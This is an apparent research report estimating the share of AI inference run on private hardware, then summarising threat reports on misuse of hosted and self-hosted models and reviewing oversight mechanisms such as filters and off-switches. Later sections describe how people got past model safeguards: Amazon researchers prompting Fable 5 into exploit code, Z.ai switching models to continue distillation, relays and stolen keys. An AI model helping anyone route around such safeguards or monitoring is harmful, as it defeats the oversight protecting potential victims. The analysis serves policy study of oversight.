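Even the real machines are seldom used. Only 1,500 of the 10,600 that Censys found answered either of its two test prompts. In the European sample, 8 to 12% had a model loaded at any given time. Ollama normally clears a model from memory about five minutes after the last request, so a machine without a loaded model has probably been idle. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, from September 2025, found about 20% actively hosting a model. If 10% of 25,000 open machines worldwide are in use at a time, that is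 2,500 machines.

Ollama can also pass requests on to models in the cloud. A machine that runs it may therefore not be running any model itself.

### Ten counts and no clear growth

Several other groups have counted open Ollama machines. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet. Cisco and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used Shodan, a similar search engine. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) draws on the company's own continuous scan. Elzer and colleagues cite a newer Shodan figure and a year-long scan by Xu and colleagues.

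| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | 2025 | Entries that answered a request | 22,831 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly 2025 | All addresses seen | 175,108 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan results | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All machines found | 21,100 |
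| Censys | The same day | Without suspected decoys | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Machines without a login | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan results | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not explained | About 300,000 |
| Elzer and colleagues | September 2026 | Shodan results | Nearly 20,000 |

Xu and colleagues, who are not in the table, saw 152,137 addresses over 362 days.

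Cyera's figure of 300,000 open machines is 28 times the 10,600 that Censys reported eight months earlier, but this is weak evidence of growth. Cyera's figure appears in a warning about a flaw in Ollama, with no method given. It may come from an index that keeps old or false entries, as FOFA's does. When Hou and colleagues contacted all 155,423 machines on FOFA's list, fewer than 15% responded, so the index overstated the number of responsive machines almost sevenfold.

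The rise in Shodan's results from 1,139 to over 25,000 is just as misleading, because most of it can be explained by Shodan becoming better at recognising Ollama. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* acknowledges this improvement but argues that it alone cannot explain a 22-fold increase. However, Censys found 21,100 machines in the same month that Cisco found 1,139 through Shodan, so nearly all of them already existed and Shodan had not listed them.

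The counts of machines open at roughly one time are much closer together. There were about 23,000 in the responses to Hou and colleagues, 25,000 on an average day of the SentinelLABS scan, 21,100 in September 2025, 25,000 in April 2026 and 20,000 in September 2026. All of these counts probably include decoys. The scanners also try different ports (numbered channels for connections), and Censys found over a quarter of Ollama machines on ports other than the usual one. Differences of a few thousand are therefore meaningless, and the figures are consistent with a modest rise or fall, but they rule out anything like a 28-fold increase.

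Local use may still be growing even if scans find no increase in open machines. Owners may have become more careful, particularly after Cyera warned in May 2026 that attackers could read prompts and passwords from open Ollama machines and urged owners to close them off. If the total number of machines doubled while the share left open halved, a scan would find the same number as before.

### Scans for larger servers

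Ollama is popular with individuals and small teams. An organisation that wants to serve a large model to many people is more likely to use vLLM, so a scan for vLLM ought to find more capable models.

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 programs and found 320,102 entries, though this total includes image generators and general programming tools. It also includes 6,077 entries for vLLM and 4,234 for llama.cpp running on its own. Only 19 of the vLLM entries, or 0.3%, responded to requests, compared with 7.5% for llama.cpp. The study therefore provides almost no information about which models people run on vLLM.

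Part of the reason may be good security, since the owner of a vLLM server can require a password-like key for every request. But some of the entries were probably not AI servers. About 2,250 of the 4,234 llama.cpp entries belonged to nine website names with no visible connection to AI, and one of these, apparently a sushi restaurant's, had 967. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and put the average error rate at 2.8%, which is hard to reconcile with so many entries under those nine names.

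A well-run private server doesn't show up in any of these counts. The company that tested GLM-5.2 on four Nvidia chips for its coding agent could serve hundreds of programmers from behind a firewall, and the only public trace would be one more download on Hugging Face.

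## A combined estimate of the share and its growth

In mid-2026, hardware that users and organisations own probably produced about 3% of the world's output tokens, meaning the tokens that models write rather than read. The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 9%, because several of the inputs are guesses. Servers in companies and other organisations produce most of these tokens, and home computers produce few.

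### How many tokens hosted models process

The estimate starts from a world total for hosted models. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited a figure from the research firm Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 5 billion a second. This was four times Google's traffic, and both were growing roughly tenfold a year. The total combines input and output. Epoch AI assumed for Google that models read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and the same ratio gives a world output of

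$$\frac{5\ \text{billion}}{9} \approx 556\ \text{million tokens per second.}$$

Later totals are much higher. Exponential View's next report put global use above 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a June figure of over 500 trillion a day for China alone. The stock research firm I/O Fund puts Google at over 3.2 quadrillion a month in May. The last two rows below come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

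| What the figure covers | Date | Reported tokens | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, Exponential View's earlier figure | Cited in May 2026 | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5 billion |
| World, Exponential View's later figure | Mid-2026 | Over 30 quadrillion a month | 12 billion |
| China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion a day | 5.8 billion |
| Google, all services | May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion |
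| Google, sold to developers | October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 0.5 billion |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 250 trillion a week | 0.4 billion |

These figures don't all count the same thing. The world total that Borri and colleagues used for May, 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, is less than half of what China alone reported for June. 虎嗅's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) explains part of the discrepancy: a broad count covers everything a company's products process, while a narrow one covers only what it sells to outside developers, and the two can differ almost fourfold for a single company.

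The Chinese figures also conflict with each other. The forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) works out to 274 trillion tokens a day. Even if June's rate held steady, China would use 92 quadrillion tokens in the second half of the year alone, so the forecast must rest on older data or a narrower count. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) still gave a figure of 5 billion tokens a second for the whole world in November, although China alone had passed that rate by June.

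The middle case here uses 12 billion tokens a second for mid-2026. The alternatives are 6 billion, in case broad counting has inflated the total, and 15 billion, in case Exponential View missed some providers.

Epoch AI's 8-to-1 ratio of input to output is also out of date, because agents take in far more tokens than they generate. On OpenRouter, input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, and agents accounted for 79% of all tokens by November. If output is still about 12% of the remaining traffic, as it was for the average OpenRouter request in 2025, it is only 3 to 4% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Output's share worldwide is probably higher, because OpenRouter attracts heavy users of agents. According to Business Engineer, total tokens grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, and output tokens grew 30-fold. If output was a ninth of the total in January 2025, it had fallen to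 8.5% by April 2026. Assuming a share of 8% in mid-2026, hosted models generated about 960 million output tokens a second.

### Home computers and built-in models

Suppose that 10 million people regularly run a model on their own computers and that each generates 50,000 output tokens a day:

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 5.8\ \text{million tokens per second}$$

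This is 1% of the 556 million calculated from the earlier world total. Both inputs are assumptions, but the internet scans provide a rough check on them.

The scans are consistent with anything from 2.5 to 25 million Ollama machines, depending on what share of owners leave theirs open to the internet. Ten million is a reasonable middle value, though some of those machines are rented servers and the scans miss people who use other programs.

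Fifty thousand tokens a day looks high for an average user. In the European scan, about a tenth of machines had a model loaded at any time. If a computer has a model loaded for a tenth of the day and generates 30 tokens a second for a tenth of that time, it produces about 26,000 tokens a day. The share of time spent generating is a guess, and home computers are probably idle more than the servers that scans tend to find. The middle case therefore uses 20,000 tokens a day, which lowers the estimate of home use to 2.3 million tokens a second.

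Built-in models on phones and laptops run on many more devices but produce very little text on each. Between 600 million and 1.2 billion devices can run one. If 400 million of them each handle 10 requests a day, and each answer is a summary or correction of 50 tokens, they also produce about 2.3 million tokens a second. No platform company publishes usage figures that could replace these assumptions.

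### Servers in companies and other organisations

For servers, the calculation multiplies the number of chips by the speed of a busy chip and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chip achieves on average over the week:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \text{chips} \times \text{speed when busy} \times \text{utilisation}$$

If installation takes six months, the chips working in mid-2026 were roughly those sold by the end of 2025. The ownership data leave at most about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for companies, governments and research bodies, not counting smuggled chips. Many of these train models or run scientific simulations. The middle case assumes that 500,000 of them run language models for their owners.

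Dell's sales suggest that this number isn't absurd. If each of its 7,500 "AI factory" customers owns one server with eight Nvidia B200-generation chips, together they have the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, and Dell has several competitors. Some of those customers bought their servers after mid-2026, but others own more than one.

How fast a busy chip generates tokens depends mostly on how many people share it. Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens a second for a full rack works out to about 2,200 per H100-equivalent, but only with hundreds of simultaneous users. The comparable figure is about 175 for the eight-chip server in the break-even table, which runs a trillion-parameter model for 100 users. The middle case uses 300 because many organisations run much smaller models, which generate tokens faster.

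Utilisation is probably low. A 40-hour working week is only 24% of the week, and few offices keep a server fully busy even during those hours, so the middle case uses 15%. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports 71.4% utilisation for all of China's computing facilities, but these include large shared data centres, which can fill idle hours with other customers' work.

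With these inputs, private servers produce 22.5 million tokens a second, nearly five times as much as home computers and built-in models together. Each private server chip averages 45 tokens a second, a bit more than a quarter of the estimated average of about 160 for hosted chips. The hosted estimate assumes that the five largest developers devoted half of the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents they used at the end of 2025 to inference, as OpenAI did, and that all other hosts together used another 3 million. The lower rate for private servers is plausible because they run smaller batches and get less traffic at night.

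### The result and the inputs that matter most

In the middle case, the three kinds of private hardware together produce 27 million output tokens a second, or 2.7% of the world total. The last column of the table below shows how the share changes when one input moves between its low and high values and the others stay at their middle values. "Low" and "high" refer to the resulting share, so the low case has the highest hosted total.

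| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share if only this input changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted tokens per second, input and output | 15 billion | 12 billion | 6 billion | 2.2–5.3% |
| Output as a part of hosted tokens | 11% | 8% | 4% | 2.0–5.3% |
| Home users | 2.5 million | 10 million | 25 million | 2.6–3.1% |
| Output tokens per home user per day | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.6–3.1% |
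| Devices using a built-in model | 200 million | 400 million | 800 million | 2.6–3.0% |
| Requests per device per day | 3 | 10 | 30 | 2.6–3.2% |
| H100-equivalents in private servers | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.6–4.9% |
| Tokens per second per busy H100-equivalent | 200 | 300 | 450 | 2.0–3.8% |
| Utilisation of private servers | 10% | 15% | 30% | 2.0–4.9% |

The estimated share depends most on the number of chips in private servers, which can change it by a factor of three, and next on the split between input and output. The number of home users, which gets much of the attention in discussions of local AI, has little effect. Even 25 million would add less than half a percentage point.

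If every input takes its low value, the share is 0.3%, and if every input takes its high value, it is 40%. Either result would require nine separate errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of

$$\exp\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{high}_i}{\text{low}_i}\right)^2} \approx 3.3$$

for the five inputs that concern hosted use and servers. This gives a low case of about 1% and a high case of about 9%. The formula ignores home computers and phones, whose errors are too small to change the range much.

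The 2.7% leaves out self-hosted models on rented machines, because the hardware belongs to a cloud company. Nobody has counted the rented chips used this way. If they produce as many tokens as the private servers do, the share that bypasses serving companies is about 5%.

### Requests, total tokens and near-frontier models

With the same middle inputs, other denominators give shares from 2 to 7%. They also change which machines make up most of the private use.

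| What is counted | Built-in models | Home computers | Private servers | Hosted | Private share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per second | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 22.5 million | 960 million | 2.7% |
| All tokens per second | 9 million | 12 million | 200 million | 12 billion | 1.8% |
| Requests per day | 4 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.9 billion | 83 billion | 7% |
| Output tokens per second from near-frontier models | None | 0.03 million | 9 million | 480 million | 1.8% |

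The request row assumes 1,000 output tokens per request, except for requests to built-in models. For hosted models, this implies about 12,500 tokens per request including input. OpenRouter's actual average was close to that, at about 15,000 (3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests over the year).

Built-in models account for two thirds of the private requests in this row. With the high values of 800 million devices and 30 requests a day, the private share of requests would rise to about 24%, almost entirely because of low-risk short summaries and corrections.

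"Near-frontier" means no more than about six months behind the best closed models. No phone model qualifies, and models on a gaming card mostly fall just short. The home figure assumes that 1.2% of home output comes from larger models, since only 1.2% of the running models in Censys' 2025 scan took up more than 50 GB. The table also relies on guesses that near-frontier models generate 40% of the tokens on private servers and half of those on hosted services. If the 40% were 10%, the private share would be about 0.5%, and private servers would still produce almost all of the private near-frontier output.

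### Published estimates of the split

Most published statements about the split between cloud and local use give only the direction of change. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, reports that more inference is moving to devices, company servers and private clouds, based on what AI companies and hardware makers are planning and selling. Deloitte expects some growth in processing on devices but advises companies to prepare for rising demand in big data centres and "enterprise AI factories". Fierce Network's *Where will AI inference happen?*, an opinion piece that came out of a conversation with an employee of the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, predicts that models will outgrow phones' batteries and chips. None of these sources gives a share that can be compared with the 2.7%.

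Tunguz (2025), an investor, put open-source inference at 1 to 3% of the market in September 2025, based on a comparison of the token volumes that companies had announced. This agrees with the estimate above only by coincidence, because open-source inference includes models that hosting companies serve, and announced volumes leave out private machines.

The 71.3 and 88.7% from the tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure how many questions a local model could answer, though they are sometimes mistaken for estimates of use. Both are far above a share of 2.7%, which suggests that the quality of local models no longer limits their ordinary use. For the market as a whole, the most informative published judgment is still the admission by Mainelli and Ma that the first wave of AI devices shifted little inference from the cloud, though they give no figure either.

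### When the share would rise

The private share rises only if private use grows faster than hosted use. If private use multiplies by $g_p$ in a year and hosted use by $g_h$, the share goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ according to

$$\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0} \times \frac{g_p}{g_h}$$

For the share to rise from 2.7% to 10% in two years, private use would have to grow twice as fast as hosted use each year. If hosted use grows tenfold a year, private use would need to grow twentyfold a year.

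Hosted use is growing very fast, although the rates vary. Google's sales to developers rose 40% in three months, equivalent to just under fourfold a year. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 46-fold between the first week of December 2025 and late November 2026. In China, daily use nearly quadrupled in the six months to June, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), citing a state research institute.

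The evidence on private hardware points to slower growth. The number of open Ollama machines has barely changed since 2025. Dell's AI customers increased by half in two quarters, a rate that would a little more than double them in a year. Its revenue from AI servers nearly quadrupled, though much of that comes from cloud companies. Central capacity is growing about as fast as sales of these servers. *Measuring the AI Economy*, published by the Bank of Canada, estimates that raw AI computing capacity in the United States more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. Better software and smaller models also let each chip generate more tokens, but hosting companies benefit from those improvements too.

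### Forces that favour private use

Small models keep getting better, so the same machine can take on more of its owner's work each year. The amount of hosted work that could easily move to private machines is also growing. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier.

Hardware limits how fast this could happen. Suppose open-weight models produce a third of all hosted output and a tenth of that work moves to private servers. The move would shift 32 million tokens a second and raise the private share from 2.7% to 6%. At 45 tokens a second per chip, it would require about 700,000 more H100-equivalents, more than all private servers contain in the middle case. At $500,000 for a server with eight B200-class chips, this capacity would cost about $18 billion.

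Agents could increase private use without new chips, because they can work at night. If this doubled the utilisation of private servers to 30%, the private share would reach 4.9%.

The shortage of computing power that Epoch AI expects would have the same effect by raising hosted prices, and there are already some signs of this. The average price of Chinese model services roughly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 金融界. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in mid-2025 to $2.40, Business Engineer reports.

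### Forces that favour hosted use

OpenRouter's customers nevertheless paid 84% less per token in late November than in early January. List prices rose for many new models, but customers moved to cheaper open models, and agents reread cached text, which hosts sell at a discount. The average price of agents' tokens fell from $1.00 per million in January to $0.12 in November. At that price, the $4,999 for a DGX Spark would buy about 42 billion tokens. That is enough for about 10,000 typical agent coding tasks, which use 4.17 million tokens each, according to Business Engineer.

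Cheaper tokens also increase hosted use. Business Engineer puts the rise at 12 to 18% for every 10% cut in price. Private owners who have already paid for their machines have no similar incentive to use them more.

Long contexts are a bigger problem for small machines than for data centres. The average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October, 24 times as many as the average request from a person. A DGX Spark would need at least 52 seconds to process that much text with a dense 30-billion-parameter model. Keeping the cache avoids reprocessing the text at every step, but with Gemma 4 31B the cache would take up about 9 GB, and each additional agent would need its own.

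Hosted services are also faster and better on hard work than even an expensive home machine. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested models on extracting and discussing diagrams of cause and effect. On a 512 GB Mac Studio, the best local model passed 76% of the tests and took 150 seconds per question on average. Three cloud models passed 83 to 89% and took 17 to 51 seconds.

The memory shortage makes it more expensive to catch up. The AI Daily Brief relays a report that Apple has asked the US government for permission to buy memory from CXMT, a Chinese supplier on a Pentagon blacklist. If even Apple has trouble finding memory, high-memory computers are unlikely to become cheap soon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap between the best open and closed models has widened slightly. This gives companies with demanding work a reason to stay with closed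 models.

The private share of output tokens is more likely to stay flat or fall than to rise over the next year. If output grows fivefold on hosted services, fourfold on private servers, and twofold on home computers and phones, the private share would fall from 2.7% to 2.0%. Private machines would still generate about 99 million tokens a second, nearly four times as many as in mid-2026.

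## Incident reports on misuse of hosted and self-hosted models

Even if only a few percent of AI use runs on private machines, that share could include much of the most harmful use. The best public evidence on where misusers run their models comes from threat reports, in which AI and security companies describe operations they have found. Most of these operations used hosted models, but many of the reports come from companies that host models and mainly see their own users.

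The most detailed incident report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes roughly 40 operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from dating fraud to weapons development. Anthropic picked them because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

### Four cases that a serving company detected

In May 2026 an automatic filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but a military institute was going to host the project. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic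 offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform then sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would have refused, while Claude went on helping to edit the project's research documents.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI banned the account. It learned about the local models only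 because the user had ChatGPT edit these reports.

In a case in Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account before the posts reached any real audience, but doesn't report what the operator did next. The operator had apparently used both companies' models, so a ban by only one of them would not have been enough.

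In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design and write a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic could see the project because the consultant used Claude to develop the software, and the company banned the account. The ban ended Claude's help with engineering, but it did not stop the surveillance because the finished platform runs on the customer's premises with local models.

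### Hosted models for development, local models in the product

Two of Anthropic's weapons cases have the same division of labour as the one in Mali. A military researcher in China used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write code for a drone swarm in which a small language model on board would choose whether to attack, observe or return. They tested the code in simulation and on real circuit boards.

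In all three cases, the hosted model did the difficult programming, while the local model did a narrower job where connecting to an American company would be impractical or unwise. The company hosting the model can interrupt such a project during development but cannot control the finished product.

### Malicious software and criminal services

Some malware calls a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists four such programs and separates experiments from software that attackers have used.

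| Malware | Model | Where the model runs | Status in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google's servers | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b | A machine running Ollama | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A service reached through Hugging Face | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever the victim's AI tools use | Depends on the tools | Used in attacks |

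The only program in the table designed for a self-hosted model was a proof of concept. PROMPTSTEAL, used by Russian state hackers, relied on a hosted copy of an open-weight model, probably accessed with stolen credentials, so the company serving the model could have logged and blocked the requests. Newer malware in the group's 2026 reports sent requests to Gemini, another hosted model.

Malware samples are fairly good evidence of whether attackers use hosted or local models. Security companies can collect samples from infected machines regardless of where the model runs, and the code usually shows which service it contacts. Size is one practical obstacle to using local models. Even a small one takes up several gigabytes, which is a conspicuous download for malware designed to stay hidden, and many victims' computers would run it slowly.

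Criminals also sell AI services to each other. The sellers of one, Xanthorox, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it. The advertisement suggests that criminal customers want a service no AI company can monitor. Google's analysts conclude that such groups struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones. That conclusion is little indication of how many download an open-weight model, which is far easier than developing one.

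The clearest real case of an operation using self-hosted models is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that publishes articles on fake news sites. By March 2024 it had published more than 19,000 articles, and analysts at the security company Recorded Future believed it was using OpenAI's technology, according to The Next Web (2024). Recorded Future (2025) found that by September 2025 the network had probably switched to two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with the safety training removed. A model that small was far behind the frontier at the time, but it was evidently good enough for propaganda, since the network kept expanding into new countries.

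### Why threat reports contain few self-hosted cases

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. The first two work only on requests to Claude, so they miss anyone who uses only local models. Anthropic learned of the local models in Mali, China and Russia because the people using them also used Claude.

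The number of known cases therefore has to be corrected for how easily each kind comes to light:

$$\frac{\text{self-hosted operations}}{\text{hosted operations}} = \frac{\text{known self-hosted}}{\text{known hosted}} \times \frac{\text{chance of discovery if hosted}}{\text{chance of discovery if self-hosted}}$$

If analysts know of 20 hosted operations for every self-hosted one, but hosted operations are 20 times as likely to be discovered, the two kinds are equally common. Nobody has measured how likely either kind is to be discovered, so the low count of known self-hosted cases is weak evidence that self-hosted operations are rare.

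The size of the bias depends on the type of misuse. Propaganda has to reach the public, so outside analysts could study CopyCop without an AI company's help. A cyberattack leaves traces with its victims, but those traces may not show which model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google's analysts have high confidence, based on the style of the code, that an AI model helped create it. They do not believe the model was Gemini, and they do not identify another. It could have been a competitor's hosted model or an open model run on the group's own machine.

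A company that hosts a model can add to what the public knows about an attack, as a Russian espionage operation shows. Microsoft described one of the group's attack methods in July 2026. Anthropic could later explain how the group had automated much of its work, because the group had used Claude. If the group had run its own model, the public would probably know only what was visible from the victims' side.

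Planning a weapon may leave no outside trace until very late, so the bias is probably greatest for some of the most serious harms.

Misuse of hosted models, like misuse of self-hosted ones, can go unreported, since many hosting companies publish no threat reports. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic saw this request only because Moonshot had forwarded it. Similar requests handled by Kimi or DeepSeek's own models would not appear in any American company's records, even though the company serving the model receives them.

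### People with a reason to avoid monitoring

Most people who run their own models want privacy, lower costs or independence from a supplier. People who plan serious harm also have a reason to avoid oversight, so they should be more likely than others to self-host. Those who do could be a tiny share of all self-hosters and still be a large share of the people oversight is meant to catch.

In a hypothetical population of a million users, 30,000 (3%) run their own models. A hundred users are planning something seriously harmful, and they are 20 times as likely as the average user to self-host, so 60 of them do. Those 60 are only 0.2% of self-hosters but most of the dangerous users. The factor of 20 is invented, and no survey could measure it, but even a factor of 5 would put 15% of the dangerous users where the companies that serve models cannot see them.

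The people who get caught are also often careless. For example, OpenAI found a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, whose members sometimes gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. More careful groups can spread their work over several models, so each company sees only a fragment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this was becoming more common. In one case, a probably Russian influence operation came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

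SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use models without owning a machine, by sending work to Ollama machines that their owners have left open to the internet. The criminals would pay nothing, and the work would run under someone else's address. SentinelLABS documents no case of this.

### Why many misusers stay with hosted models

Many misusers still work hard to keep using hosted models. Google's analysts found state-backed and criminal groups building systems for anonymous, large-scale access to the premium versions of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a customer's account. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

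Someone who takes such risks for an unreleased model presumably thinks the best models are worth it. Ordinary stolen access is more ambiguous evidence. The account's owner pays the bill and the activity appears under the owner's name, so a criminal might prefer stolen access to a local model of the same quality.

Convenience also seems to affect which models people choose. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models kept the researcher on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. By then, a model running on a gaming graphics card could match GPT-5 at medium effort, and GPT-5 is newer than Sonnet 4 and probably better. The researcher might have got more help from a local model with no filters, but apparently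 stayed with a familiar service.

This evidence has the same bias as the rest, because it covers only people whom a serving company managed to observe. It does show that many capable and well-funded groups still use hosted models, including Russian and Chinese state actors with strong reasons to avoid American companies. Monitoring hosted models therefore still catches serious misuse. These groups will probably rely on the higher quality of hosted models longest for difficult work such as finding new software flaws. That advantage has mostly disappeared for propaganda and simple fraud, and it will disappear for more kinds of misuse as local models improve.

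Misuse of hosted models is also making open models better. Anthropic says Alibaba covertly collected Claude's answers and reasoning through thousands of fraudulent accounts, in more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba used such material to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, the first two of which include some of the strongest models that can run on a gaming graphics card. Z.ai ran a similar campaign aimed at hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. When Claude Fable's safeguards got in the way, Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. How much either developer gained is unknown, but Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

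## What oversight loses when inference moves, and which controls remain

In June 2026 the US government forced two leading AI models offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users.

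The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

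R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that on 13 June, one day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. No order could withdraw that model in the same way. Once people have downloaded the weights, no company can switch off their copies, add a new filter to them or list who has them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove that it had.

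The June withdrawal also removed less capability than it seemed to. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the capability that prompted the order stayed available throughout.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

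The off-switch used in June is one of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy of oversight during inference. Six monitor use, seven verify what is running, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated their readiness based on the services that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the technical basis | 15, including account identity, output filters, rate limits and the off-switch |
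| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2: sorting requests by the experts a model activates, and proof of the software a server runs |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and the work would take five to ten years | 2: mathematical proof that a certain model wrote an output, and a hardware certificate for each output |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1: measuring the energy each request uses |

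A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, but another careful reader would probably reach similar ones.

Ansari then asked whether each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. Against a state-level deployer, none is adequate and only three work partially.

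Commercial platforms can't log or filter a model that a state runs on its own servers, or a copy of Qwen that a hobbyist runs on a gaming card. Ansari rates seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against deployers with few resources, but those ratings are based on commercial services, so they are of little use for judging oversight of a hobbyist's own machine.

Even the three partial ratings look generous for a state that hosts its own models. For example, Ansari gives rate limits a partial rating because a deployer would still need a commercial platform to operate at large scale, but a government with its own data centres wouldn't need one.

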